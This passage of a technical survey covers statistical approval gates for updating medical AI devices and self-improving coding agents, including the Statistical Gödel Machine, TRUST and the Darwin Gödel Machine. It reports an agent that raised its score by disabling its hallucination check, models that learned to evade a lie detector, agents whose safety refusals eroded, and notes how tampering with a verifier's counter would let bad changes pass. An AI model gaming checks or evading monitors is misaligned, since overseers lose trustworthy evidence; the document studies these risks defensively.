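In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Two such updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine updates in 200 steps and lost about 7 points on each measure. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost about a point or less.

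In the second, the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Reset did best and Baseline did badly, approving about 42 updates in 100 steps. Once the model had improved from 70% to about 80%, the first version was too low a standard to protect the gains.

A policy needs to compare each update with the latest version to protect recent gains and with a fixed earlier version to stop small losses from adding up, because neither comparison does both.

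The other two simulations measured how much this caution slowed improvement. In one, the developer retrained a simple model on a growing set of patients. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95%, but BAC and BABR took longer to get there. In the other, every candidate was 4 points better than the incumbent, and BAC and BABR again approved improvements more slowly. The study's text reports a final gap of 4 points between BABR and Reset in this simulation, but the preprint's table shows both at about 80%. Blind did best in both simulations because most candidates were good, and a gate can only help when some are bad.

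### The shrinking error budget

BAC could limit bad approvals over a device's whole life instead of in a moving window. But each test would then permanently use up part of BAC's error budget, leaving less and less power to approve good updates. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the Greek letter for a test's error rate.

If the lifetime error budget is 0.2 and each test uses half of what remains, the first test can have an error rate of 10%, but the tenth can have only 0.02%. To keep an 80% chance of approving the same true improvement, the tenth test needs about four times as many patients as the first, and the twentieth nearly eight times as many. A more even split slows the decline, but a fixed budget cannot give an unlimited number of tests equal shares. Wu and colleagues cite the study as a forerunner of gates for self-improving AI systems, where the same problem arises.

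The 15-step window avoids alpha-death by returning the budget for old tests, but it weakens the guarantee, because the limit allows two or three bad approvals in total over 200 steps. BABR can also gain budget through benchmarks, but in the retraining simulation the model improved too slowly for this to help much.

Feng and colleagues conclude that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

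### When patients or outcomes change

The guarantees also assume that new patients resemble earlier ones. In another simulation, each candidate was worse than the incumbent on average, but the two models' performance rose and fell at different times, so the candidate sometimes looked better. BAC approved fewer than one update per run on average, yet final specificity was 63%, compared with 77% without updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of past candidates stays stable before relying on either policy. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval policies for changing populations.

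The study leaves out models whose predictions affect the outcome they predict. If a warning leads a nurse to prevent a patient's collapse, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records could learn to stop warning about the patients it helps most, and the change could pass an accuracy test on the same records.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let a device maker include a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan, in its application to FDA to sell the device. If FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues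 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Under FDA's December 2024 guidance, the description should list a limited number of specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether they will apply to every device or only those at certain hospitals. It should also state whether software will install the changes automatically. If so, FDA suggests setting boundaries on the range of updates. These boundaries are gain limits, and the maker has to propose them before it knows what later versions will look like.

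The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and installation. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The maker should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Reset and Baseline each make one of these comparisons.

This prevents performance from falling far below the original but does not fully protect later gains. Suppose a device improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, and the margin is 1 point for both comparisons. Eleven updates that each lose 1 point could still take it down to 79%. Under BAC's rule of comparing with every approved version, the limit would be 89%. An appendix to the guidance includes a broader question about how the maker will compare performance with "previously validated versions", so a plan could adopt the stricter rule. The 2024 text sets no standard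 margin and no error budget for a series of updates, leaving the acceptance criteria to each plan.

FDA illustrates the boundary of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within a margin of the original's | The maker wants to claim that the model predicts instability before it starts |
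| Skin-lesion software | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | It uses a thermal camera, or patients use it themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining improves its advice for one group of patients | The maker tests the same change against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | It detects more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | It also looks for collapsed lungs |

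The ventilator example shows that a planned change falls outside the plan if the maker does not test it as agreed. Changes to a device's intended use always fall outside the plan. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of its products or a court injunction.

### When an update fails

Under the protocol that FDA recommends, if an update misses its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and keep using the current model instead of the update. The maker may test the update again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably something like a corrupted data file. Retesting is reasonable if the fault is real, but each retest gives an unacceptable update another chance to pass.

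The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance for problems that appear after installation. It asks whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version "if applicable", but does not require them in every plan.

A separate rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many makers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later application. FDA recommends that this application summarize the changes so far and the device's current performance, but does not intend to re-review whether each planned change was adequate. This check is lighter than the periodic expert review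 that Feng and colleagues proposed, and it happens only if the maker applies again.

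## Statistical gates for self-improving agents

A software agent may propose dozens of changes to itself in a single run and must judge them all with a limited supply of test questions, whereas a device maker can wait for new patients before each update. Most such agents keep the language model fixed and change its harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. Since 2025 researchers have designed gates that use statistics to decide which changes to keep. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. TRUST, a later gate, limits the share of adopted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse.

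### Why a higher score is not enough

The usual gate is greedy, adopting any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a set of validation questions. Suppose there are 40 questions and the two versions do equally well on 34 of them. If the versions are equally good overall, the candidate has an even chance of winning each of the other six, so it wins at least four, and is adopted, 34% of the time. An agent that tried 30 such worthless changes would adopt about ten.

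*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes an agent that wrote programs for APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. A candidate harness added an instruction to check that the program passed the problem's first example before stopping. Of 40 problems, four improved and two got worse. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so a greedy gate adopted the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. One of these problems asked for the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year, given weeks of five working days and two days off. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks. The new program got that right but ignored days left over after the last full week when calculating the largest number, and it failed four of the five test cases.

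Reusing questions causes a different error, because the agent can fit its changes to them. In another experiment, the agent designed and tested its changes on the same 20 questions. By the tenth round, its score on those questions had risen by 24.44 points, but its score on separate questions had fallen by 2.15 points. One adopted change stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga album together with its answer, so the agent answered that question correctly the next time. But the agent also retrieved the stored case for any new question containing the word "album", which left it fewer source paragraphs to read. The change lowered the score on separate questions from 54.55% to 48.00%, with thirteen answers getting worse and none improving.

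Testing many changes makes both errors more likely. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the greedy gate to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. In its experiments, small language models edited their own prompts for school mathematics problems when no large improvement was available. Greedy gates adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these, depending on the model, brought no gain on separate questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none, so its changes were wasteful but not harmful.

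Adding validation questions reduces the noise only slowly, while the number of attempts keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A statistical gate keeps the incumbent until the evidence for the candidate is strong enough. Several recent gates measure the evidence with an e-value, which works like the winnings from a bet. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and runs both versions on the same questions. It ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. Before each remaining question, it stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on the candidate:

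- if only the candidate is right, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ;
- if only the incumbent is right, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth can't rise above 1, whatever the stopping rule. If the test stops as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α, and such a candidate reaches that threshold with probability p, the average wealth is at least p/α. Since the average can't exceed 1, p is at most α. This result, known as Ville's inequality, is why the test accepts a candidate when the e-value reaches 1/α.

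With α = 5%, the gate accepts a change when its wealth reaches 20. If it stakes half its wealth each time, it needs eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), or ten wins if there is one loss. The APPS change had four wins and two losses, which would have left a wealth of about 1.3. In any order, those results would have produced a peak wealth of at most 5.1.

An e-value also lets the gate check after every question and stop early. With an ordinary fixed-size test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate. ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, is this bet with a stake of one half and α = 5%. To test whether PACE could still recognise a real improvement, the study gave each agent one harmful instruction that the agent could learn to remove. In each run, PACE adopted that correction and nothing else. The greedy gate adopted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42%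 of them brought no gain. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. When the planted fault was milder, PACE's caution limited its gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the greedy gate.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. A run with 1,000 worthless candidates could still adopt 50 of them on average.

### An error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and have since revised, sets one limit for the whole run. Schmidhuber's original machine needed a proof that a change was useful. This one needs only statistical evidence that the candidate has a higher average score. It works as follows:

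1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It selects one candidate. The gate then fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test, so that none of them can change once results arrive.
3. For the kth attempt, the gate sets aside an error allowance α(k) and records it before looking at any result.
4. The gate runs both versions on the same fresh samples. If the e-value reaches 1/α(k), the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
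5. The gate counts the allowance as spent even if the attempt fails or breaks off, and the agent continues from the version now in use.

If δ is the error budget for the whole run, one suitable rule for sharing it out is

α(k) = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the allowances are summed. The total therefore never exceeds δ, however many attempts the agent makes.

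The guarantee follows from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. At attempt k, the chance that the candidate is worthless and the gate accepts it anyway is at most α(k). By the union bound, the chance of ever adopting a worthless change is at most α(1) + α(2) + …, which is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, so each candidate may build on everything the agent has learned. With δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted change is a real improvement, in which case the true score never falls.

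The practical question is how much evidence a real improvement needs to pass. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for a simpler test, which looks at the results only once:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. For δ = 0.05, a gain of 2 points and a 90% chance of acceptance, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Error allowance | e-value needed in the betting test | Sufficient paired tests |
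|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 92,000 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 112,000 |

The number of tests required depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of the attempt. Confirming a 10-point gain takes only about 2,400 paired tests on the first attempt and 3,700 on the tenth. The formula also assumes the worst-case variance in score differences. If the two versions score differently on only 10% of the questions, a standard approximation gives about 2,600 paired tests for a 2-point gain on the first attempt and 5,300 on the tenth. Even these numbers are large when each test is a long programming task.

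If the gate can't collect more evidence for later attempts, the shrinking allowance gradually stops it from accepting changes, as happened with the medical approval policies. Wu and colleagues calculated this for simulated results of +1 or −1 with a true average gain of 0.1 and at most 512 observations per attempt. Their betting test accepted such a candidate 24% of the time on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. The size of the stake partly explains these low rates, but under the same limits no test could have accepted the candidate more than 14.6% of the time on the tenth attempt. They also prove that under these conditions the gate accepts only a finite number of changes, even if the agent runs forever, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when the last one comes.

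### Testing the budget

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a task small enough to calculate every true score. A program had to choose how finely to divide an interval when estimating the integrals of 36 functions. It started with 16 subdivisions and could move among seven settings from 8 to 64. Its score was the share of integrals it estimated within a given tolerance. They ran each policy 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. Screening used eight paired results, and a candidate that did better then went through a confirmation test of up to 1,024 more. "Per-test limit" in the table means an error rate of 5% for each candidate, with no error budget for the whole run.

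| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired results per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Per-test limit | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Per-test limit | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
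| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, the gate eliminated all observed false acceptances and raised the final score by 1.84 points, but it needed 8.9 times as many paired results. At the stricter tolerance, it also needed extra paired results but brought no improvement. The per-test limit did just as well at both tolerances with less evidence, so this experiment supports confirming changes on fresh data but not adding a budget for the whole run.

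A second simulation, with artificial gains and losses, did show a difference between the two policies. False acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget and 3.35% to 3.95% with the per-test limit. But almost all the errors that the budget prevented were changes with no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. When the larger gains were 0.25, the agent adopted 5.0 useful changes per run with the budget and 5.4 with the per-test limit. When they were 0.10, it adopted 0.3 and 1.3. The budget reduced the final score in all four versions of the simulation. A strict limit on any false acceptance is therefore not worth the lost improvements when the typical mistake is harmless. It makes more sense when one bad change could do lasting damage, or when the run will include thousands of attempts.

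The gate has also controlled updates to a real image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After 90 passes through the training data, the program made three copies of the classifier, trained each for 20 more passes at a different learning rate, and proposed the best as a replacement. The confirmation test compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, a gain of 11.948 percentage points in accuracy, and the gate adopted the candidate.

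The next round started from the adopted model. The new candidate scored 0.428 points higher on the development images, but it won 401 times and lost 405 times on the confirmation draws, so the gate kept the incumbent where a greedy gate would have switched. On a final check of 12,804 unused images, the rejected candidate was 0.039 points ahead, so switching would have made almost no difference.

Each confirmation took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours. This was only one run with two attempts, and the per-test limit would have led to the same decisions. The first version of the work reported more adopted changes in several learning tasks. In their revision, Wu and colleagues treat those results as exploratory because some of the plotted lower bounds on the gain were below zero and so did not justify adoption.

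### Limiting the share of bad updates

TRUST, which Gao, Qi and Cui introduced in 2026, counts errors in a way that allows more changes through. Its false evolution rate is the expected value of

unacceptable updates adopted / all updates adopted,

with the ratio set to zero if the agent adopts nothing. An agent that makes 20 changes, one of them bad, has failed by the standard of the Statistical Gödel Machine. By this one it has an error share of 5%.

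The budget q limits that share. In each round, the gate spends part of the budget still left. If it spends an amount c and the agent has already adopted R updates, the error allowance for the round is

α = c × (R + 1).

With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, equal spending gives c = 0.01 in every round. The first candidate has an allowance of 1%, so it needs an e-value of 100. After four adoptions, the allowance is 5% and an e-value of 20 is enough. Each adoption therefore makes the gate more lenient, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine gets stricter with every attempt. The guarantee holds because a bad update adopted after R earlier adoptions makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final number of adoptions. The chance of adopting it is at most the allowance α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) = c to the expected share of bad updates, and the values of c add up to no more than q.

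A language model helps decide each candidate's share of the budget. Before validation, it reads the candidate and the record of earlier rounds, then scores the change on points such as safety and how well it should generalise. More promising candidates get larger shares. In one case, the incumbent's instructions told the agent to answer every question with the first title it saw. The candidate added a rule for splitting up complex questions but kept the faulty instruction, so the language model recommended a very small share. The gate rejected the candidate, which it would have accepted under equal shares, and later adopted a better one. Because the language model makes its recommendation without access to the new results, a bad recommendation can waste the budget but cannot break the guarantee. The benefit of using the language model is uncertain, since final scores averaged 44.91% with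 it and 43.78% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

The gate also has a loss tolerance ε, like the non-inferiority margin in the medical tests. An update counts as unacceptable only if its true score is lower by ε or more. If D is the difference in score on one question, from −1 to 1, the e-value changes at each question by the factor

1 + η × (Y − u)/u, with Y = (1 + D)/2 and u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ.

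Here η is the stake, and the last term, ζβ, corrects for reused questions. With ε = 0.10 and no reuse, u is 0.45. A tie gives Y = 0.5, which is above u, so it counts in the candidate's favour. With η = 0.5, 40 ties would bring the e-value to 8.7. This makes the gate much more likely to accept a change that seems to make no difference.

TRUST sets a higher standard for accepting a candidate to correct for reused validation questions. It draws up to 40 questions per round from a pool of 200 and returns them afterwards. ζ is the chance that the next question has appeared in an earlier validation, and β is an allowance for how much reused questions may inflate a bad candidate's results. The main experiments used β = 0.01, which corresponds to 2 points of score. Nobody has a method for estimating the right value. When the agent reused the same 20 questions in one experiment, the gap between its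 scores on validation questions and on separate questions grew by an average of 2.7 points a round. That test was harsher than the normal procedure, but it shows that a 2-point allowance is not obviously safe.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, so the case for TRUST rests more on its observed performance. With q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, up to 30% of adopted updates could each lower the score by 10 points or more. Smaller losses, such as the 8-point drop from the APPS change, would not count as errors at all. A series of such losses would be the same bio-creep that non-inferiority margins allow in medical models.

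### Results on three benchmarks

Gao, Qi and Cui compared five gates on APPS, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and on DROP, which tests reading and simple calculation. They tested each benchmark with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and did five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. They built deliberate weaknesses into every starting harness to leave room for large improvements. The table averages results over the six combinations, with scores from 300 separate questions. It counts every adopted update that failed to raise the score, without any tolerance. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier score to a later one.

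| Gate | Final gain, points | Adopted updates that did not improve the score | Improving candidates adopted | Mean maximum drawdown, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

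TRUST nearly eliminated the bad updates and the falls in score, and it had the highest average gain. Its lead over the greedy gate was only 1.2 points, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. When an agent has large faults, the gains from repairing them offset many of the mistakes that a careless gate lets through. The difference between the gates would probably matter more over a longer run, because the greedy agent's score kept falling back after its early gains.

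PACE made slightly fewer errors than TRUST, although its guarantee covers only one candidate at a time. TRUST gained 2.4 points more because it adopted more of the useful changes. The loss tolerance and the growing error allowance seem to have helped more than the guarantee for the whole run.

The Statistical Gödel Machine's poor result is weak evidence about its general design. With 40 questions per round, the Hoeffding test used here required a measured lead of about 32 points in the first round and 47 in the tenth, which hardly any single change could achieve. The ImageNet-100 run used 25,000 paired draws and a test better suited to counting wins and losses.

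The tolerance, ε, proved hard to set. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, TRUST adopted no updates at ε = 0. It gained 4.9 points at 0.05 and 11.6 at 0.10, where 10% of adopted updates failed to improve the score. At 0.15 the gain was the same, but 58% of adopted updates failed to improve the score, and the mean maximum drawdown rose from 0.02 to 5.33 points. A developer can find the tolerance above which many more updates fail by experiment, but only with a large set of separate questions, which most agents lack.

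### Good changes that cannot pass

False rejections are easy to overlook because they cause no visible failure. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for them directly in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first posted as Safe Harness. Their gate accepts a candidate only if it does sufficiently better on tasks where the incumbent fails and its results on tasks where the incumbent succeeds change by no more than a set amount.

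Suppose the incumbent fails on 30% of tasks, and the gate allows an average change of 5 points on the rest. In the worst case, that whole change is a loss, lowering the overall score by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. The gain on failed tasks must therefore add more than 3.5 points to the overall score, plus an allowance for measurement error. This requirement also limits how far the agent can improve. If it fails on only 3% of tasks, fixing them all adds 3 points, which can't outweigh a possible loss of 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the maximum. But they prove that, in the worst case, any reliable gate needs more and more test runs as the agent nears a perfect score and the remaining gains shrink.

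In one experiment, an agent used three methods to propose changes to a harness for data-science programming problems, making 96 proposals with each. Tests on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target for improvement, though these estimates were very uncertain. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each of four groups of proposals, passed two proposals from one method and none from the others. Further runs confirmed that one rejected proposal raised the score on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points. The gate used too little evidence to detect such improvements. A developer who saw only that progress had stopped might have tried to improve the agent's ideas, when adding validation tasks would have been an easier remedy.

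### What the guarantees take for granted

These gates assume that the objective stays the same, since the claim that a score never falls makes sense only if the score keeps its meaning. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system also revises its evaluation criteria, higher scores may only reflect a change in what it measures. The score is also usually an average, so a change that helps slightly on most tasks but fails disastrously on one in 10,000 can legitimately pass. Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not limit such rare, severe losses.

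The samples must also represent the work the agent will do. The ImageNet-100 result applies to one fixed pool of images, and a certificate based on last month's tasks may not cover next month's. This assumption is especially doubtful when the agent influences its own data. A coding agent that changes how it works also changes which files, errors and partial solutions it meets later. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a system called SEA for this situation. It reuses the budget rule of the Statistical Gödel Machine and subtracts a penalty for the shift that each change may itself cause. The correct penalty depends on a quantity that someone must know in advance, and Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the agent will not necessarily get worse. SEA's live programming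 tests left out this gate to save time, so they do not settle the question.

Finally, the agent must be unable to alter the verifier. Wu and colleagues put the scoring program, access to the confirmation data, the test itself and the record of spent budget in a protected layer that no candidate can change or bypass. The record needs as much protection as the test, because an agent that could reset the attempt counter from 10 to 1 would need an e-value of 40 instead of 2,200. It could then keep resetting the counter until a worthless change passed. Restarting the software could also reset the counter by accident, so the gate must store it permanently before each test begins.

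*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness but cannot change the interface that runs it, the check on which files it may edit, the isolated test environments or the scan for cheating. The paper recommends keeping the same restrictions for deployed agents and reviewing the rewritten code before deployment.

An agent under a statistical gate is less free to modify itself than a Gödel machine, which may replace its own proof searcher if it can prove the change worthwhile. Changing the agent's verifier requires a separate argument that the new one is valid, which a certificate from the old verifier does not provide.

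## The Darwin Gödel Machine and tests that the system learns to beat

The Darwin Gödel Machine is much more permissive than a statistical gate. It keeps every version of itself that can still edit code and uses benchmark scores to decide which versions to develop further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built it on the idea that as a coding agent gets better at programming, it should also get better at reprogramming itself.

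### An archive of coding agents

The system starts with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. The model never changes, so the agent can edit only the Python code around it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the agents it has kept. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.
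2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, each agent tries 10 tasks and then, if it can still edit code, 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two gets another 140. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold by judgement, after seeing how noisy the scores were in early runs.

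The archive keeps weak agents because they may lead to better ones. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the final best agent scored lower than its parent, so a rule that accepted only agents that outscored their parents would have ended that lineage.

Several restraints were outside the agents' control. The agents could not edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. They ran under strict time limits in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access. People monitored the scores and code changes, and they could use the archive's record of each agent's ancestry to trace a change or return to an earlier version.

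### How much it gained

Each run produced 80 new agents, and the SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. On 50 tasks, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 7 points, and picking the best of many noisy scores favours agents that scored high by chance.

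The system made its editing tool more precise, so that it could view selected lines and replace a single passage. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues then tested each of the two best agents on the benchmark that had played no part in its selection:

| Benchmark used for selection | Benchmark used for testing | Starting agent | Best agent |
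|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent selected on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one selected there, which is good evidence that it had become a better programmer. The gains from Polyglot carried over much less. The SWE-bench agent also did well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent.

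Two comparisons each removed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to later agents could not improve the editing. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so a bad edit made later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. However, the version without an archive accepted any edit that left the agent able to edit code, even if the score fell. The second comparison therefore shows that keeping an archive works better than replacing the agent regardless of score, but it doesn't test whether an archive works better than keeping the current agent until a better one is found.

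### Successors

By 2026, later systems had changed how the search chooses parents and how much of the search process agents can edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, another successor, made the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

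Hyperagents did better with an editable improvement procedure than with a fixed one over the same number of rounds, which Pu and colleagues count among the strongest evidence that revising such a procedure can help. They also caution that the advantage of evolving agents over simple search can disappear when both get the same feedback and computing budget. Agents in Hyperagents also inherited an instruction to skip checking that a website is genuine, so a bad change can persist in more places when more of the system is editable.

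### The agent that defeated its check

Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on a safety problem, hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. One agent raised its score by defeating the check for hallucination instead of fixing the problem. The sandbox did not prevent this, because an agent can defeat a check without leaving the sandbox. The agent didn't need any harmful intent either, since the search selects whatever scores well.

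Suppose 1,000 edits include 20 that repair most of a fault and score 90%, and one that disables the check and scores 100%. Picking at random among the edits that scored at least 90% gives a real repair 95% of the time, while picking the highest score always gives the edit that disables the check. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but picking the highest score selects its one mistake. The archive reduces this effect during the search, because the 20 real repairs would together have many more offspring than the false one. It doesn't help when developers choose the top-scoring agent for use.

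A threshold test for a failure therefore stops being good evidence once the system has been selected for passing it. The MH-96 had a simpler version of this problem, because a quiet signal could mean either that there was no oscillation or that the oscillation was not reaching the filter. In a self-modifying system, the search can find ways to keep the signal quiet. Pu and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which training language models against a lie detector taught some of them to evade it.

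Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach, as the statistical gates require, prevents tampering, but the search can still find behaviour that the verifier scores incorrectly, as happens when training over-optimises a reward model. Developers therefore also need a separate test that never influences selection. Such a test is hard to preserve, because if they reject an agent for failing it and then resume the search until another passes, they are selecting on it too.

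Some of the gains are real, as the results on the unused benchmark show. But a trick can also produce a high score on the selection test, so a high score there is not enough to show that the system has improved.

### Drift in what the score leaves out

An agent can also get worse in ways that its score does not measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve by changing their model's weights, their memory, their tools or their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). In two experiments, they let agents improve on ordinary programming tasks and then asked them for harmful code:

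| What changed | Practice | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with a safety prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three rounds on SWE-bench | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 20 rounds on short programming problems | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The first agent summarised strategies from past tasks and read them before new ones. Its refusal rate fell by 45 points, even though its weights stayed the same. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself reversed only part of the drop. The second agent ended up attempting each task three times and then choosing among the attempts. It favoured detailed answers, which were sometimes more dangerous when the request was harmful.

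Changing the weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues trained models that set themselves coding tasks and solved them, and tested the models' safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined fairly steadily, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

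In a customer service simulation, the decline was sudden. The agent remembered its past cases and ratings, and Shao and colleagues tested it with 10 queries after every 10 rounds. It was stable until round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A limit on the size of each change would not have helped, because a single remembered case is a very small change. The example comes from one simulated run, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how often.

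Tools can also become unsafe when an agent reuses them for a riskier task. In 25 test cases, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar but riskier one. Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent left out a safety check when using it. A gate that measured only whether the first task succeeded would have approved many of these tools.

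These failures differ from defeating a check because the agents had no safety test to beat, and their practice rewarded something else. A conservative fallback can respond to such drift only if someone measures the property that practice didn't reward. Once that measurement influences which changes are kept, selection can favor changes that beat it too.

### When the test changes with the agent

Updating a test as the agent improves may not keep the test useful. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied evaluation metrics that evolve together with an agent's skills. According to Pu and colleagues, a metric for written reports came to pass almost every case after its fixed reference points were removed. A separate score for the agent's skill improved at the same time, so the agent may have been getting better while the metric became useless for telling good reports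 from bad ones.

Shared mistakes can have the same effect. Pu and colleagues describe models that reviewed generated code more favourably as the code got worse. They also describe pairs of systems, one setting tasks and the other solving them, that increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Fixed anchors let developers compare new and old standards on the same cases. But an agent can fit fixed cases more easily over time, so developers also need new cases that the agent has not seen.

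Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried a limit on drift itself. Their Goal Drift Index compares a system's current answer with its first one:

0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the spread of answers + 0.21 × change in layout + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

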